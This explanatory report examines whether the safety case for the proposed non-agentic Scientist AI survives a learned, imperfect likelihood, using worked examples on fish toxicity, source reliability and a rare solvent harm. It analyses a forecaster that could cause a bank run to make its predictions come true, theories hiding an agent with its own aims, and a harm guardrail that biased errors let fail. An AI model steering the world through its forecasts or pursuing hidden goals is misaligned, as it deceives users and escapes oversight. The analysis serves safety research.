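# Whether the Safety Case for a Non-Agentic Scientist AI Survives an Imperfect Learned Likelihood

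## A scientist AI and the likelihood it relies on

Scientist AI is a proposed design for an AI system that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues offer it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act to reach an objective. They want scientists to use it for research and developers to use it as a check on agents whose actions nobody fully trusts.

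The safety case for a scientist AI rests on Bayesian statistics. Given fixed starting assumptions and data, Bayes' rule allows exactly one answer to a question, so a system that computed this answer could not choose a different one to please or mislead the person asking. No real system can do the full calculation. It requires the likelihood, which measures how well each candidate explanation predicts the data, and when people write explanations in ordinary language, a neural network has to estimate the likelihood. The safety case therefore depends on a component that makes mistakes, and the question is how much of the case still holds despite them.

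### Bayes' rule with three fish

A theory here is a candidate explanation of the data that assigns probabilities to observations. Suppose a toxicologist puts three fish in water that contains a new compound. Two die within a day and one lives. She has two theories. The first is that the compound is toxic at this dose, meaning that each exposed fish has an 80 per cent chance of dying. The second is that the compound is harmless and each fish in a laboratory tank has a 20 per cent chance of dying of something else.

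Before the experiment she thinks toxicity unlikely and gives it a probability of 0.10. This is the theory's prior. Its likelihood is the probability it gives to what she then observed, and because the fish live or die independently under either theory, she can multiply the three separate probabilities. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers into a posterior, the probability of the theory after she takes the data into account:

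P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Likelihood | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0128 | 0.0288 |
| Posterior | 0.31 | 0.69 |

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.0416, gives the last row. The toxicologist can then forecast the fate of a fourth fish without deciding which theory is right. She averages the two theories' forecasts, weighting each by its posterior, which gives 0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2, or about 0.38.

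The same update is shorter in odds. The toxic theory started at 1 to 9, and the data multiplied its odds by four, to 4 to 9. Natural logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, with evidence measured in nats. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.72, so the factor of four from the three fish is roughly 1.39 nats of evidence for toxicity.

In the example, the toxicologist sets the prior by judgement. A general-purpose system needs a rule. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, a 2024 post by Bengio, suggests favouring short theories by making a theory's prior proportional to 2 to the power of minus L, where L is the number of bits needed to write the theory down. Prior odds of 9 to 1 then mean that the less likely theory takes about three more bits to write down.

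### From the 2024 post to the 2026 design

Bengio's post asked for an AI that keeps track of every theory still plausible given the data and refuses any action that one of those theories predicts would cause major harm. A year later, in February 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) split the system into a world model, which generates causal theories with their posterior probabilities, and an "inference machine", a neural network that turns those weighted theories into answers. Bengio and colleagues planned to fine-tune an existing frontier model into a safety check for other AI systems in the short term, and to train a new model from scratch in the long term. Later in 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit, to build the system. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the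 most detailed account of the design, with formal definitions and a safety theorem.

The 2026 design centres on the Predictor, a network that takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output 0.05. A language model instead predicts which words come next in a text, so it can assign a high probability to a false sentence that people often repeat. LawZero therefore rewrites the training text to distinguish "source S said X" from "X is true", a step it calls contextualization. It also requires that no training signal depend on what happens in the world after the system releases an answer, a condition called consequence invariance.

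Given a query, the Explainer generates a few latent statements for the Predictor to consider. The data do not directly show whether these statements are true, but the statements might explain what the data do show. If a record reads "Author A wrote that compound C is toxic", the Explainer must include "compound C is toxic". The Predictor then assigns the probabilities. It can answer a query directly, or it can sample truth values for several sets of latent statements, calculate the probability of the answer given each set, and return the average. The second method is a rough version of what the toxicologist did for the fourth fish.

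*The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls the two components the estimator and the generator, and holds only the estimator to a high standard of neutrality. In their view, a misleading argument from the generator does no harm as long as the estimator judges it impartially. This view depends heavily on the estimator's probabilities.

The third part, the guardrail, is the Predictor used in a different role. Before the system releases an answer, the guardrail estimates the probability of a harm the designers have specified, once assuming the answer is released and once assuming the system abstains. It converts both probabilities to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first. If the excess reaches a threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of a number. In LawZero's illustration, a user asks whether a certain procedure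 would yield five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance of harm from releasing that figure, and the system withholds it. If the chance of harm when the system abstains were, say, 1 per cent, the excess would be about 3.7 nats.

### Where a learned likelihood enters

In the textbook version of the problem, the likelihood is the easy part. Bengio and colleagues (2025) used the example of wet grass to explain why they need a neural network. The probability that the grass is wet if it is raining is simple to state, but the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet requires a sum over every other possible cause, from snow to a neighbour's sprinkler. For realistic problems no computer can finish that sum, so the network approximates it.

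This division of labour holds when theories are computer programs, as the 2024 post suggested they could be, because one can run a program and read off the probability it gives to the data. One can't run a sentence such as "the compound is toxic at this dose", so someone or something has to judge how probable two deaths and a survival are if the sentence is true. The 2025 paper allows theories in natural language as well as formal ones, so it needs to explain how such judgements are made.

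Systems that combine language models with Bayes' rule differ in how much they leave to the language model. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) gives it the smallest role. The language model turns a user's description of a problem into several candidate models in Stan, a programming language for statistics, and ordinary statistical inference on each program supplies the likelihood. A poor language model may propose poor programs, but it does not score them. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), GPT-4 proposes rules that might explain a set of labelled examples, and a fixed formula scores them. With an initial mislabelling rate of one in a hundred, each example that contradicts a rule lowers the rule's score by a factor of 99.

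Two other systems rely more on the language model. The method in *Verbalized Particle Posterior* (2026) keeps a collection of hypotheses in plain prose. The language model makes predictions from each one, and the likelihood depends on how often those predictions match the true labels. The formula is again fixed, but the language model determines what each hypothesis predicts. The system in *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) relies on the language model most. In an animal guessing game, it asks a language model whether a candidate animal fits all the questions and answers so far, and uses the probability of the reply "Yes" as the candidate's score. It then discards candidates that score below 0.2 and rescales the remaining scores into a posterior. The model's score replaces the likelihood, so a single misjudgement can remove the right animal from the list.

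The 2026 Scientist AI belongs at this end of the range. Formally, it has an exact likelihood. Its theories are causal models, each a program that computes whether a statement is true from its causes and some random noise, and the training target is the exact posterior over all of them. But the trained Predictor never runs these programs. It works with statements, and the same network gives both the probability of an observation given the latent statements and the probability of the latent statements themselves. The Explainer can't serve as an independent check, since Bengio and colleagues describe it as "not an independent source of truth".

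Bengio's 2024 post sorted the errors a network could make about the posterior into three kinds: missing a plausible theory, admitting a spurious one, and getting the probabilities slightly wrong. He worried most about missing theories, because one of them might be the theory that predicts a catastrophe. He thought spurious theories were easier to catch, because one can draw theories from the network and test each against the data. That test requires calculating a likelihood, so it is an independent check when the likelihood is exact. When the network has learned the likelihood, a theory that it overrates will tend to pass. Only the rest of the training data then remains to correct the network, through the 2026 training objective, which penalizes probabilities that are inconsistent with one another.

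Suppose a network in the fish experiment has to score the toxic theory from its wording alone, and scores it as if "toxic" meant nearly always fatal, with probability 0.95 for each death and 0.05 for the survival. The likelihood falls from 0.128 to 0.045, an error of about one nat. The survival lowers the log-likelihood by 1.39 nats, and the two deaths together raise it by 0.34. The posterior for toxicity drops from 31 per cent to 14, and the forecast probability that the fourth fish dies drops from 38 per cent to 30, even though the network's version of the toxic theory is deadlier than the toxicologist's. A rule against any exposure with more than a one-in-three chance of death would protect the fourth fish under the exact posterior but not under the learned one.

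All four systems above use pretrained language models, but Bengio and colleagues say they do not initialize the Predictor from one, because their guarantees assume enough contextualized training data for the meanings of statements to generalize. They allow for experiments that fine-tune such a model with the Scientist AI objective to compare the two approaches. Fornasiere and colleagues add that a network with random initial weights starts with no coherent goals.

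Measurements of how badly language models estimate likelihoods therefore apply to the full design only by analogy, but the analogy seems reasonable. The 2026 paper cites the semantic competence of existing language models as a reason to expect the Predictor to understand statements, and anyone who accepts that inference should probably also expect the Predictor to share those models' known weaknesses. The measurements apply directly to the short-term plan of 2025, because a guardrail made by fine-tuning an existing model starts out with that model's errors.

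### What counts as an error

It is not obvious that the network in the fish example made a mistake, because the theory was stated in words that did not include the number 0.8.

On one view, the probabilities the network assigns under a prose theory define what that theory means. "Toxic at this dose" then means that 95 per cent of exposed fish die, and the likelihood of 0.045 is correct by definition. The remaining risk is that no available theory fits the world. If the true death rate is 80 per cent and the only available theories put it at 95 and 20 per cent, then with enough fish the posterior will settle on the first, which is closer, and its forecasts will keep overstating deaths. Proofs about Bayesian methods commonly exclude this situation by assuming that a correct theory is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability.

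On the other view, the theory has an intended meaning, which the network can represent wrongly. The toxicologist meant 80 per cent and the network supplied 95, so the likelihood is wrong even if the network is perfectly consistent about it. This error could be measured where the intended meaning is definite, but often it is not. Another competent toxicologist might have meant 70 per cent or 90, and within that range there is no fact about which figure is correct.

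Bengio and colleagues mostly write from the second point of view. They require that the Predictor not confidently exclude the intended reading of a statement unless the data rule it out, so that any ambiguity shows up as uncertainty in its answers. They expect the Predictor to meet this requirement because the same words recur across paraphrases, translations, measurements and reports from many sources, and a private meaning that suited some of these records would fit badly with the others. They call this an assumption and propose tests for it, such as whether the Predictor's answers stay the same under paraphrase. Their argument also draws on the first view, because it makes a statement's meaning depend on its role in the network's whole system of probabilities.

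The first view does not reduce the safety problem. A person who asks the system whether the compound is toxic is using the word in her own sense. If the system answers 14 per cent for a compound that kills 95 fish in a hundred, the answer misleads her even if the likelihood is faultless. The discrepancy now lies in how the system interprets the question rather than in how it scores the theory. A guardrail has the same difficulty with the word "harm". It therefore makes sense to reserve "likelihood error" for a departure from the intended meaning, and to treat the lack of any fitting theory as a separate problem.

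Likelihood errors in this sense do damage in different ways. A likelihood is biased if it is off in the same direction over a whole class of cases, for example if the network always treated "toxic" as more lethal than toxicologists intend. It is incoherent if its numbers could not all come from one probability distribution, for example if the network gave the same fish a 0.95 chance of dying and a 0.20 chance of surviving, or if its score for the experiment changed with the order in which the report listed the three fish. Bengio and colleagues concede that the Predictor will never represent a fully consistent distribution. A likelihood is exploitable if a search can find the places where it is wrong. An Explainer, or a user with an interest in the outcome, could try thousands of wordings for a theory and keep the one with the highest score, which may score highest because of a mistake in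 the network rather than anything in the data.

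## Why the design is claimed to be honest and non-agentic

The damage done by a wrong likelihood depends on how the safety argument uses it. Bengio and colleagues make three separate claims. The honesty claim is that the prior, the data and the class of theories determine every answer, and that the answer's consequences have no influence on it. The non-agency claim is that the Predictor has no goals and few means of pursuing any. The convergence claim, which they put most strongly in 2025, is that more data and computing power make the system more accurate and safer at the same time. A system could satisfy one of these claims and fail another. For example, it could have no goals and still be too inaccurate to rely on.

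### Honest but fallible

In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic". They use the Bayesian posterior as their standard because Bayes' rule has no separate step at which a system could decide what to report.

Honesty in this sense allows for error, as the authors acknowledge. The posterior can mislead if the data are few, the prior is poor or no candidate theory is correct. The network adds mistakes of its own, because it has only limited computing power with which to approximate the posterior. The paper therefore keeps two distributions apart. P* is the unknown distribution that actually generated the data, and Pₙ is the posterior after n observations. The Predictor learns to match Pₙ. Its training loss J, which measures disagreement with the target, must satisfy

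J(Q) = 0 if and only if Q(y | x) = Pₙ(y | x) for every query (x, y)

where Q(y | x) is the probability the Predictor gives to statement y in context x. P* does not appear. In the fish experiment the compound either is toxic or it isn't, but after three fish the correct output is 31 per cent, and no amount of computing power would improve on it.

This choice of target narrows the safety argument. Bengio and colleagues leave out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes, and treat whether the posterior identifies the hazards that matter as a separate question. If the records on a solvent are so sparse that the posterior gives it a 1 per cent chance of being poisonous, a guardrail that agrees with the posterior may well allow a recommendation to use it, and this is not a failure under their argument.

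With a learned likelihood, an answer can be non-strategic without being calibrated. The network that treated "toxic" as meaning "nearly always fatal" gave 14 per cent, where the toxicologist's own likelihood gives 31. Its answer was non-strategic because it had no motive. However, if her prior and death rates are right, about 31 in every 100 compounds with this record are toxic, so the answer was not calibrated. Most of the argument against deception requires only that answers be non-strategic, but any person or system that acts on the number, including the guardrail, also needs it to be calibrated.

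The honesty claim also depends on the inputs. Someone could choose the prior or the records so that the posterior steers its readers towards a particular outcome, and the Predictor would faithfully pass on that influence. Bengio and colleagues therefore require both inputs to be neutral. They do not list the likelihood, because in their formal model each theory supplies its own. A likelihood that comes from a network seems to need the same condition. A language model tuned on human approval might consistently give slightly higher scores to theories people like to hear. Its likelihood would be fixed, but the raters' preferences would have shaped it.

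### Recording who said what

The accuracy of a posterior is limited by the records it starts from, and most of the available records are text. Fornasiere and colleagues see two problems with training on text directly. People write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a network that learns to continue their sentences also learns how they pursue their goals. Much of what people write is also false. If people flooded the internet with claims that the Earth is flat, every extra copy would make a language model's error harder to fix.

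Contextualization is the proposed remedy. Bengio and colleagues allow exactly two kinds of record. A factual observation holds a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. A communication act records that a named source uttered something, along with the venue and the date. Nearly all ordinary text falls into this category, including sentences that are neither true nor false. "Hello!" becomes the true statement that a certain person said "Hello!". The paper illustrates the method with a claim from the Flat Earth Society, which holds that the Earth's upward acceleration accounts for what others call gravity:

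| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Source text | The Earth is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Stored record | The Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². |
| Latent statement | "The Earth is accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", with a probability that the Predictor must estimate |

The stored record is true whether or not the claim about the Earth is. The system can therefore learn from the record without accepting the claim, and it learns more about the society than about the Earth from further copies.

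Some invented numbers show how the Predictor should weigh such a record. Suppose the society would publish this sentence with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.90 if it were false, since its members believe it either way. The record favours the claim by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or only about 0.05 nats. Measurements of gravity are much stronger evidence. Gravity is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 at the poles, but a rigid Earth accelerating upward should give the same reading everywhere. If these readings have probability 0.99 when the claim is false and 0.001 when it is true, they count against it by 6.9 nats.

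Contextualization separates the claim from the fact, but how much the claim should count still depends on a likelihood, here 0.90. If the network estimated that the society would publish a false sentence of this kind only 30 per cent of the time, the same record would favour the claim by 1.15 nats, not far short of the 1.39 nats of evidence for toxicity from the three fish. In medicine, history or politics, most of the evidence consists of what people have said, so the Predictor needs good estimates of how often particular sources are wrong, and why. The dates and names in the records help with these estimates, but the Predictor still has to make them.

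Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn such estimates because facts make economical explanations. If compound C really is toxic, that one fact accounts for what laboratory reports, safety labels and newspapers say about it. A causal model without the fact has to explain each of them separately, and so assigns the records a lower likelihood. However, a popular mistake can be just as economical. "Most people believe that C is toxic" also accounts for the labels and the newspapers, and only measurements, or implications that fail to hold, can separate the belief from the fact. Bengio and colleagues classify the dominance of factual explanations as an assumption to test, and they specify contextualization only through its requirements, without an algorithm.

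### The three pillars of agency

Contextualization should make the Predictor less likely to copy the goals of the people whose text it reads. Bengio and colleagues (2025) argue that the Predictor has no goals of its own, starting from a definition of agency with three components, or "pillars".

Affordances are the actions open to a system and the influence those actions give it. A person with locked-in syndrome, fully conscious but unable to move, has essentially none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. A model that only learns to predict human text lacks goal-directedness, although developers can add goals through instruction tuning and users can supply them in prompts. Intelligence covers knowledge, memory and reasoning.

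The three pillars, intelligence, affordances and goals, are all matters of degree. The 2025 paper argues that a system needs all three to pose the kind of danger it describes, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. A year later, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote more cautiously that removing one pillar substantially reduces the risk. The Scientist AI is meant to keep its intelligence while having few affordances and no goals. Its designers restrict two pillars because they don't fully trust any single barrier.

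Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system that only answers questions can still do a great deal through the people who believe it. They argue that the Scientist AI's affordances are more limited because each question has exactly one correct probability, so the system cannot choose its answer. They identify one gap in this argument. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the question assumes something impossible, both the numerator and the denominator are zero. Any answer then satisfies the training objective, and a hidden process could use that freedom to influence the reader, so they would screen out inconsistent questions. An approximate network has some of this freedom even on consistent questions, since training never brings its error to zero.

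The claim that the Predictor has no goals rests partly on its lack of memory. Each query starts a fresh instance, and the same query always gives the same result, so the network has nowhere to keep a plan between queries. This argument covers only the Predictor itself. A user who repeatedly asks it what an expert would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result has built an agent around it. Bengio and colleagues accept this and rely on the guardrail, access restrictions and law to address it.

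The posterior itself might still favour a theory with a hidden agent inside it, one that explains the data and also encodes aims of its own. The 2025 paper argues that such a theory would be penalized in both the prior and the likelihood. Ten extra bits of instructions for the agent lower the theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, or 6.9 nats. The network also has limited compute, so using some of it on the agent's plans should make its predictions of the data worse, which lowers the likelihood. The prior penalty follows from counting bits, but the likelihood penalty requires a network that scores the worse predictions as worse. A network that overrated the agentic theory by 6.9 nats would cancel the prior penalty from all ten bits. The paper says this threat needs more research.

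### Forecasts that come true because someone published them

Even a system whose only goal is accuracy can have a reason to change the world. Suppose a regulator asks the system how likely a bank is to fail this month and publishes the answer. Two different answers could each be correct once published. If the answer is 10 per cent, depositors stay calm and the bank's chance of failing is 10 per cent. If it is 99 per cent, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 per cent.

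Suppose the developers reward the system for the accuracy of its published forecasts, using the standard logarithmic penalty. The average penalty is 0.33 nats for the forecast of 10 per cent and 0.06 for the forecast of 99 per cent, because a near-certain failure is easier to predict. Training would push the system towards causing the bank run, even though nobody had given it the goal of making the bank fail. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues raised the general worry that a system that maximizes its long-term accuracy benefits from making the world more predictable.

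Consequence invariance removes the reward. As Bengio and colleagues define it, the requirement covers the training loss, the rule for updating the network and the choice of which saved copy to deploy, so developers cannot keep the copy whose forecasts did best after release. But they may record what happened to the bank as an ordinary dated observation and use it as data in a later training run.

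The Predictor must still account for how forecasts move depositors, or it will be wrong about banks. The 2026 design therefore treats each released prediction as an intervention, a term from causal statistics for setting a variable by hand instead of observing it. An analyst who learned that a well-informed system had released a figure of 99 per cent would infer that the bank's accounts were bad. Treating the figure as an intervention blocks that inference. The accounts lie in the past, so the Predictor must consider only the figure's effect on what depositors do next. Fornasiere and colleagues accordingly describe training questions that ask the network what the probability would be if it were to output q, for many values of q. For the bank it should answer 10 per cent when q is 0.10 and 99 per cent when q is 0.99, and it gains nothing by preferring one case to the other.

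Something still has to choose which figure to publish. Bengio and colleagues require a released figure q to satisfy

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where "do" marks the intervention. In words, the Predictor would still give the figure after allowing for the effect of publishing it. The bank has at least two such figures. Other questions may have none, such as a market forecast that traders always act to defeat, and then the system releases the figure that comes closest. The choice belongs to the scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, which must follow explicit rules that people can audit. The 2026 paper lets the scaffold prefer the figure with the lower predicted harm. Fornasiere and colleagues instead suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the figure that commits least about the future. Both rules would probably choose 10 per cent for the bank, but they need not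 agree in general. A rule that weighs harm puts a goal back into the system, in a place where people can read it.

This arrangement depends on knowing how depositors would react to figures that nobody has published. A network that underestimated how nervous depositors were might judge a 40 per cent forecast self-consistent, release it and cause a bank run without having any goal. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem. To avoid it, the 2025 paper proposes asking for the forecast on the assumption that the system's output has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it at once. That yields a single figure for the bank, but it doesn't answer the regulator's question, because the regulator intends to publish the forecast.

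Because it is hard to tell by inspection whether a training procedure contains a hidden signal from consequences, Bengio and colleagues also state the requirement mathematically. They consider two futures that are interchangeable under the prior, such as a coin landing heads or tails tomorrow, and swap them throughout the description of the world while leaving the past unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a Predictor and its swapped counterpart identically. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and the published forecast shifts the odds. A Predictor that respects the symmetry between up and down cannot steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to steer equally strongly towards −5. They acknowledge that it could still hold the number at 0, which stays the same when up and down are swapped.

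The paper proves that the exact posterior is consequence-invariant, using only the facts that the data lie in the past and that the prior treats the swapped futures alike. The proof doesn't depend on accurate predictions, so a Predictor that gave every statement the same probability would also be consequence-invariant. A trained Predictor can fail to be, because its errors may happen to favour one of the swapped futures. The paper therefore imposes the condition on the training process, but concedes that it is difficult to certify even there.

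This concession bears on the 2025 paper's definition of goal-directedness, in which having a preference means breaking a symmetry between outcomes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a classifier that places double weight on one of its classes. If doubling the weight doubles the odds, it shifts the log-odds of every answer by 0.69 nats. If the class is "harmless", a likelihood biased towards it by 0.69 nats would produce the same answers, so questioning the two systems could not distinguish them. They differ in their history, because somebody chose the doubled weight, while the bias is a mistake that nothing selected for its effects. The non-agency claim is therefore mainly about how training works, and much less about what the answers look like.

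### More computing power and more data

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current AI systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power, and they want their design to reverse that trend. Their training objective has a single best solution, the correct conditional probability for each query. The network can train on examples generated by the world model as well as on real records, so only computation limits the supply of training examples. A larger network trained for longer should come closer to the correct probabilities, which leaves less room for answers that serve some other purpose.

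More computation moves the network towards the posterior for the data it already has, while new data move the posterior itself. The posterior should converge on the truth if the observations are informative and the class contains a correct theory. The toxicologist needs more fish to get beyond 31 per cent. A network that outputs 14 per cent needs a better approximation, and more fish would not in themselves correct its interpretation of the word "toxic".

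The 2025 paper also complicates the convergence claim. Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice the inference machine will have to estimate the likelihoods itself, so the network helps compute the target it is learning to match. If its likelihoods are wrong, a training loss of zero could mean only that its outputs are consistent with its own errors.

They predict the direction of one such error. When a theory takes a lot of computation to apply, the network will tend to miss observations the theory makes probable, and will therefore underestimate its likelihood. Quantum mechanics in principle covers large molecules, but the network could not work out what it implies for them, so the posterior would favour the approximations of chemistry, which take less computation. They consider this reasonable, since scientists do the same. The learned posterior also therefore favours theories that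 are easy to compute. A hazard that shows up only after a long calculation, such as a slow interaction between two drugs, would get too little weight until the network had enough computing power to do the calculation.

By 2026, Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume convergence, meaning that the gap between the Predictor and the posterior shrinks towards zero on nearly all the queries that come up in use. They derive from this that overconfident answers become rare. They count an answer as overconfident if, for example, the Predictor gives more than 95 per cent where the posterior gives less than 90. Any such answer is off by more than five percentage points, so these answers become rare once nearly all the gaps are smaller than that. The result allows for exceptions on unusual queries, and it measures overconfidence against the posterior, so it does not count mistakes that the Predictor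 and the posterior share.

The simplest version of the safety argument rests on the same assumption. If the Predictor approaches the posterior, and if a guardrail using the exact posterior would keep the total added risk acceptably low over the whole deployment, then the real system is safe in the limit of training. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee the second condition, because answers that are each acceptable to release could together lead to harm. A separate theorem, on how rarely training should produce dangerous Predictors, is meant to extend the conclusion to every stage of training before the limit.

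This report sorts the premises below by what they require of the likelihood. Bengio and colleagues do not sort them this way, so the sorting is an inference from their definitions and arguments, and some of the lines are open to dispute. A fixed likelihood always gives the same score for the same theory and data, and is not shaped by anything that happens after the system releases an answer. An accurate likelihood also comes close to what the theory implies under its intended meaning.

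| Claim | Premise | Likelihood required | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Each query has one answer, whatever its consequences | Fixed, with scores that are consistent with one another | Bayes' rule returns a single number for consistent inputs, right or wrong |
| Honesty | The answer is calibrated | Accurate | An error in the likelihood carries over to the posterior |
| Honesty | Reports of what people said carry the right weight | Accurate | The weight depends on how often a source would say something false |
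| Non-agency | Training contains no signal from consequences | Fixed | A wrong score carries no news of what happened after release |
| Non-agency | The Predictor keeps no memory between queries | Fixed | This is a property of the network's design |
| Non-agency | Theories with hidden agents score badly | Accurate, apart from the penalty in the prior | An overrated theory can make up for its extra length |
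| Non-agency | The system foresees the effects of its own forecasts | Accurate | Choosing a self-consistent figure requires knowing how people react |
| Convergence | The training loss has one minimum | Fixed, with scores that are consistent with one another | The scores define one target, whether or not it is the right one |
| Convergence | The minimum is the exact posterior | Accurate | Otherwise training converges on the learned posterior |
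| Convergence | More data favour the correct theory | Accurate, with a correct theory in the class | Each new observation passes through the likelihood |

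## How small constant errors build up in the posterior

Several of the premises above need an accurate likelihood, but no network will learn a perfect one. In the fish experiment, the network's interpretation of "toxic" lowered the toxic theory's log-likelihood by about one nat in total, which reduced its posterior from 31 per cent to 14. A general-purpose system would score its theories against millions of records instead of three fish. With that many records, whether the safety argument survives depends less on the size of each error than on whether the errors are in the same direction.

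### The accumulation formula

Take two theories, A and B, and n observations, z₁ to zₙ, that are independent under each theory. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is a sum:

log [P(A | data) / P(B | data)] = log [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ [log P(zᵢ | A) − log P(zᵢ | B)]

Each term in the sum is the weight of evidence from one observation. If a network supplies the log-probabilities and each is wrong by at most e nats, then in the worst case every log-probability is e too high under A and e too low under B. After n observations, the log-odds of A over B are too high by 2ne.

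The same limit applies to the posterior of a single theory. The errors can raise its prior times its likelihood by a factor of at most exp(ne), and lower the total over all theories, by which Bayes' rule divides, by at most the same factor, so

exp(−2ne) ≤ learned posterior / exact posterior ≤ exp(2ne)

An error of 0.01 nats is small, about the difference between a probability of 0.80 and one of 0.808. But after 1,000 observations, the limit on the total error is 20 nats, a factor of about 485 million in the odds. A theory with exact odds of one in a million could then appear to be the favourite at nearly 500 to 1.

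The total error would reach this limit only through bad luck or a strong bias toward one theory, because only the difference between the network's errors under the two theories enters the sum. If the network overrates the chance of rain in Montreal by the same amount under both theories of compound C, the error cancels. Errors of varying sign also cancel in part. Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01 nats. Their sum grows with the square root of n, so after 1,000 observations the log-odds are typically off by 0.01 × √2 × √1,000, or 0.45 nats, which is a factor of 1.6 in the odds. After a million observations they are typically off by 14 nats, whereas constant errors could add up to 20,000. Real evidence grows in proportion to n, so it eventually outweighs random errors of this kind.

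A single network's errors are unlikely to be independent, though, because the network makes the same error whenever it scores the same kind of observation under the same theory. Each fish either dies or lives, so the network repeats only two errors per theory across a thousand fish. Errors can average out only across many different kinds of observation, and even then any general tendency to favour one theory would remain as a bias.

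### When a wrong theory overtakes the true one

How much bias a system can tolerate depends on how fast the data separate the theories. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this speed. For a true theory T and a rival R, it is the average weight of evidence for T over R when T generates the data:

D(T‖R) = average over z drawn from T of [log P(z | T) − log P(z | R)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two theories is never negative, and it is zero only if they make the same predictions. If a compound really kills 80 per cent of fish, the divergence from the theory that it kills 20 per cent is 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 1.39, or 0.83 nats per fish.

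In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) show that with independent observations the log-odds of the true theory over any rival rise on average by D(T‖R) per observation. If the true theory has a prior above zero and all the theories differ, its posterior tends to one as data accumulate. Their proof uses the exact likelihood, and they list the effect of approximation error among the open problems.

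Let b be the average amount per observation, over data drawn from T, by which errors in the network's likelihood favour R over T. Each observation then changes the learned log-odds of T over R by D(T‖R) − b on average. If b is smaller than D(T‖R), the odds still come to favour the true theory, but more slowly. If b is larger, the odds of the rival grow exponentially with the amount of data. Since b can't exceed 2e, the odds will eventually favour T over any rival for which D(T‖R) is more than 2e.

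The fish example shows both outcomes. A network that takes "toxic" to mean a 95 per cent death rate, when the true and intended rates are both 80 per cent, loses 0.14 nats per fish. The harmless theory's divergence is 0.83 nats, so the error hardly matters in that comparison, and a larger experiment would settle on "toxic". The result changes if we add a third theory, that the compound is moderately toxic and kills 60 per cent, and the network interprets it correctly. This theory's divergence from the truth is only 0.09 nats, less than the 0.14 lost on "toxic". After 100 fish with about 80 deaths, the exact likelihood favours the toxic theory over the moderate one by about 9,400 to 1, but the learned likelihood favours the moderate theory by about 125 to 1.

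Data on more fish would make this worse, which limits the convergence claim that Bengio and colleagues made in 2025. Extra computing power may well reduce the error e, but more data raise n, and if e stays fixed, the system becomes more confident in whatever its biased scores favour. Training on the same records won't necessarily correct the mistake either, because the moderate theory does predict the deaths better than the toxic theory when the network scores both. The network misreads the word "toxic", and prediction loss on the mixture of theories does little to correct that once another theory predicts the deaths well.

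To match the exact posterior to within one nat in the worst case, the per-record error e must shrink in proportion to 1/n, to below 0.0000005 nats for a million records. Favouring the correct theory in the long run is far easier, because the bias only has to stay below each rival theory's divergence from the correct one. The Scientist AI's formal target is to match the exact posterior, but a guardrail could probably work if the AI only favoured the correct theory in the long run, provided that no dangerous rival is very close to the truth.

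### A rare harm

Dangerous rivals can lie very close to the truth when the harm is rare. Suppose a solvent injures 1 per cent of the people who use it, and a rival theory puts the figure at 0.01 per cent. Each injury favours the true theory by a factor of 100, or 4.6 nats. Each safe use favours the rival by 0.01 nats. The divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.0001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.9999) ≈ 0.036 nats

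per use. A system that learns from every kind of text will see few such uses. If one record in 1,000 describes a use of the solvent, and the two theories agree about everything else, the divergence per record falls to 0.000036 nats.

A bias of 0.00004 nats per record in favour of the rival is therefore enough to hide the danger. The table compares the next user's predicted risk under each posterior, starting from even odds and with injuries occurring exactly as often as the true theory predicts.

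| Records | Uses of the solvent | Evidence for the true theory (nats) | Bias towards the rival (nats) | Forecast risk, exact | Forecast risk, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 3.6 | 4 | 0.97% | 0.41% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 36 | 40 | 1.00% | 0.03% |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 362 | 400 | 1.00% | 0.01% |

Suppose a guardrail blocks an answer when the excess log-odds of harm reach 3 nats, and the risk if the system abstains is 0.01 per cent. With the exact posterior, the excess for a recommendation to use the solvent is about 4.6 nats, so the guardrail blocks it. With the learned posterior, the excess is 3.7 nats after 100,000 records, and the guardrail still blocks the recommendation. After a million records the excess has fallen to 1.2 nats and the guardrail lets the recommendation through, so the additional data has made the system less safe.

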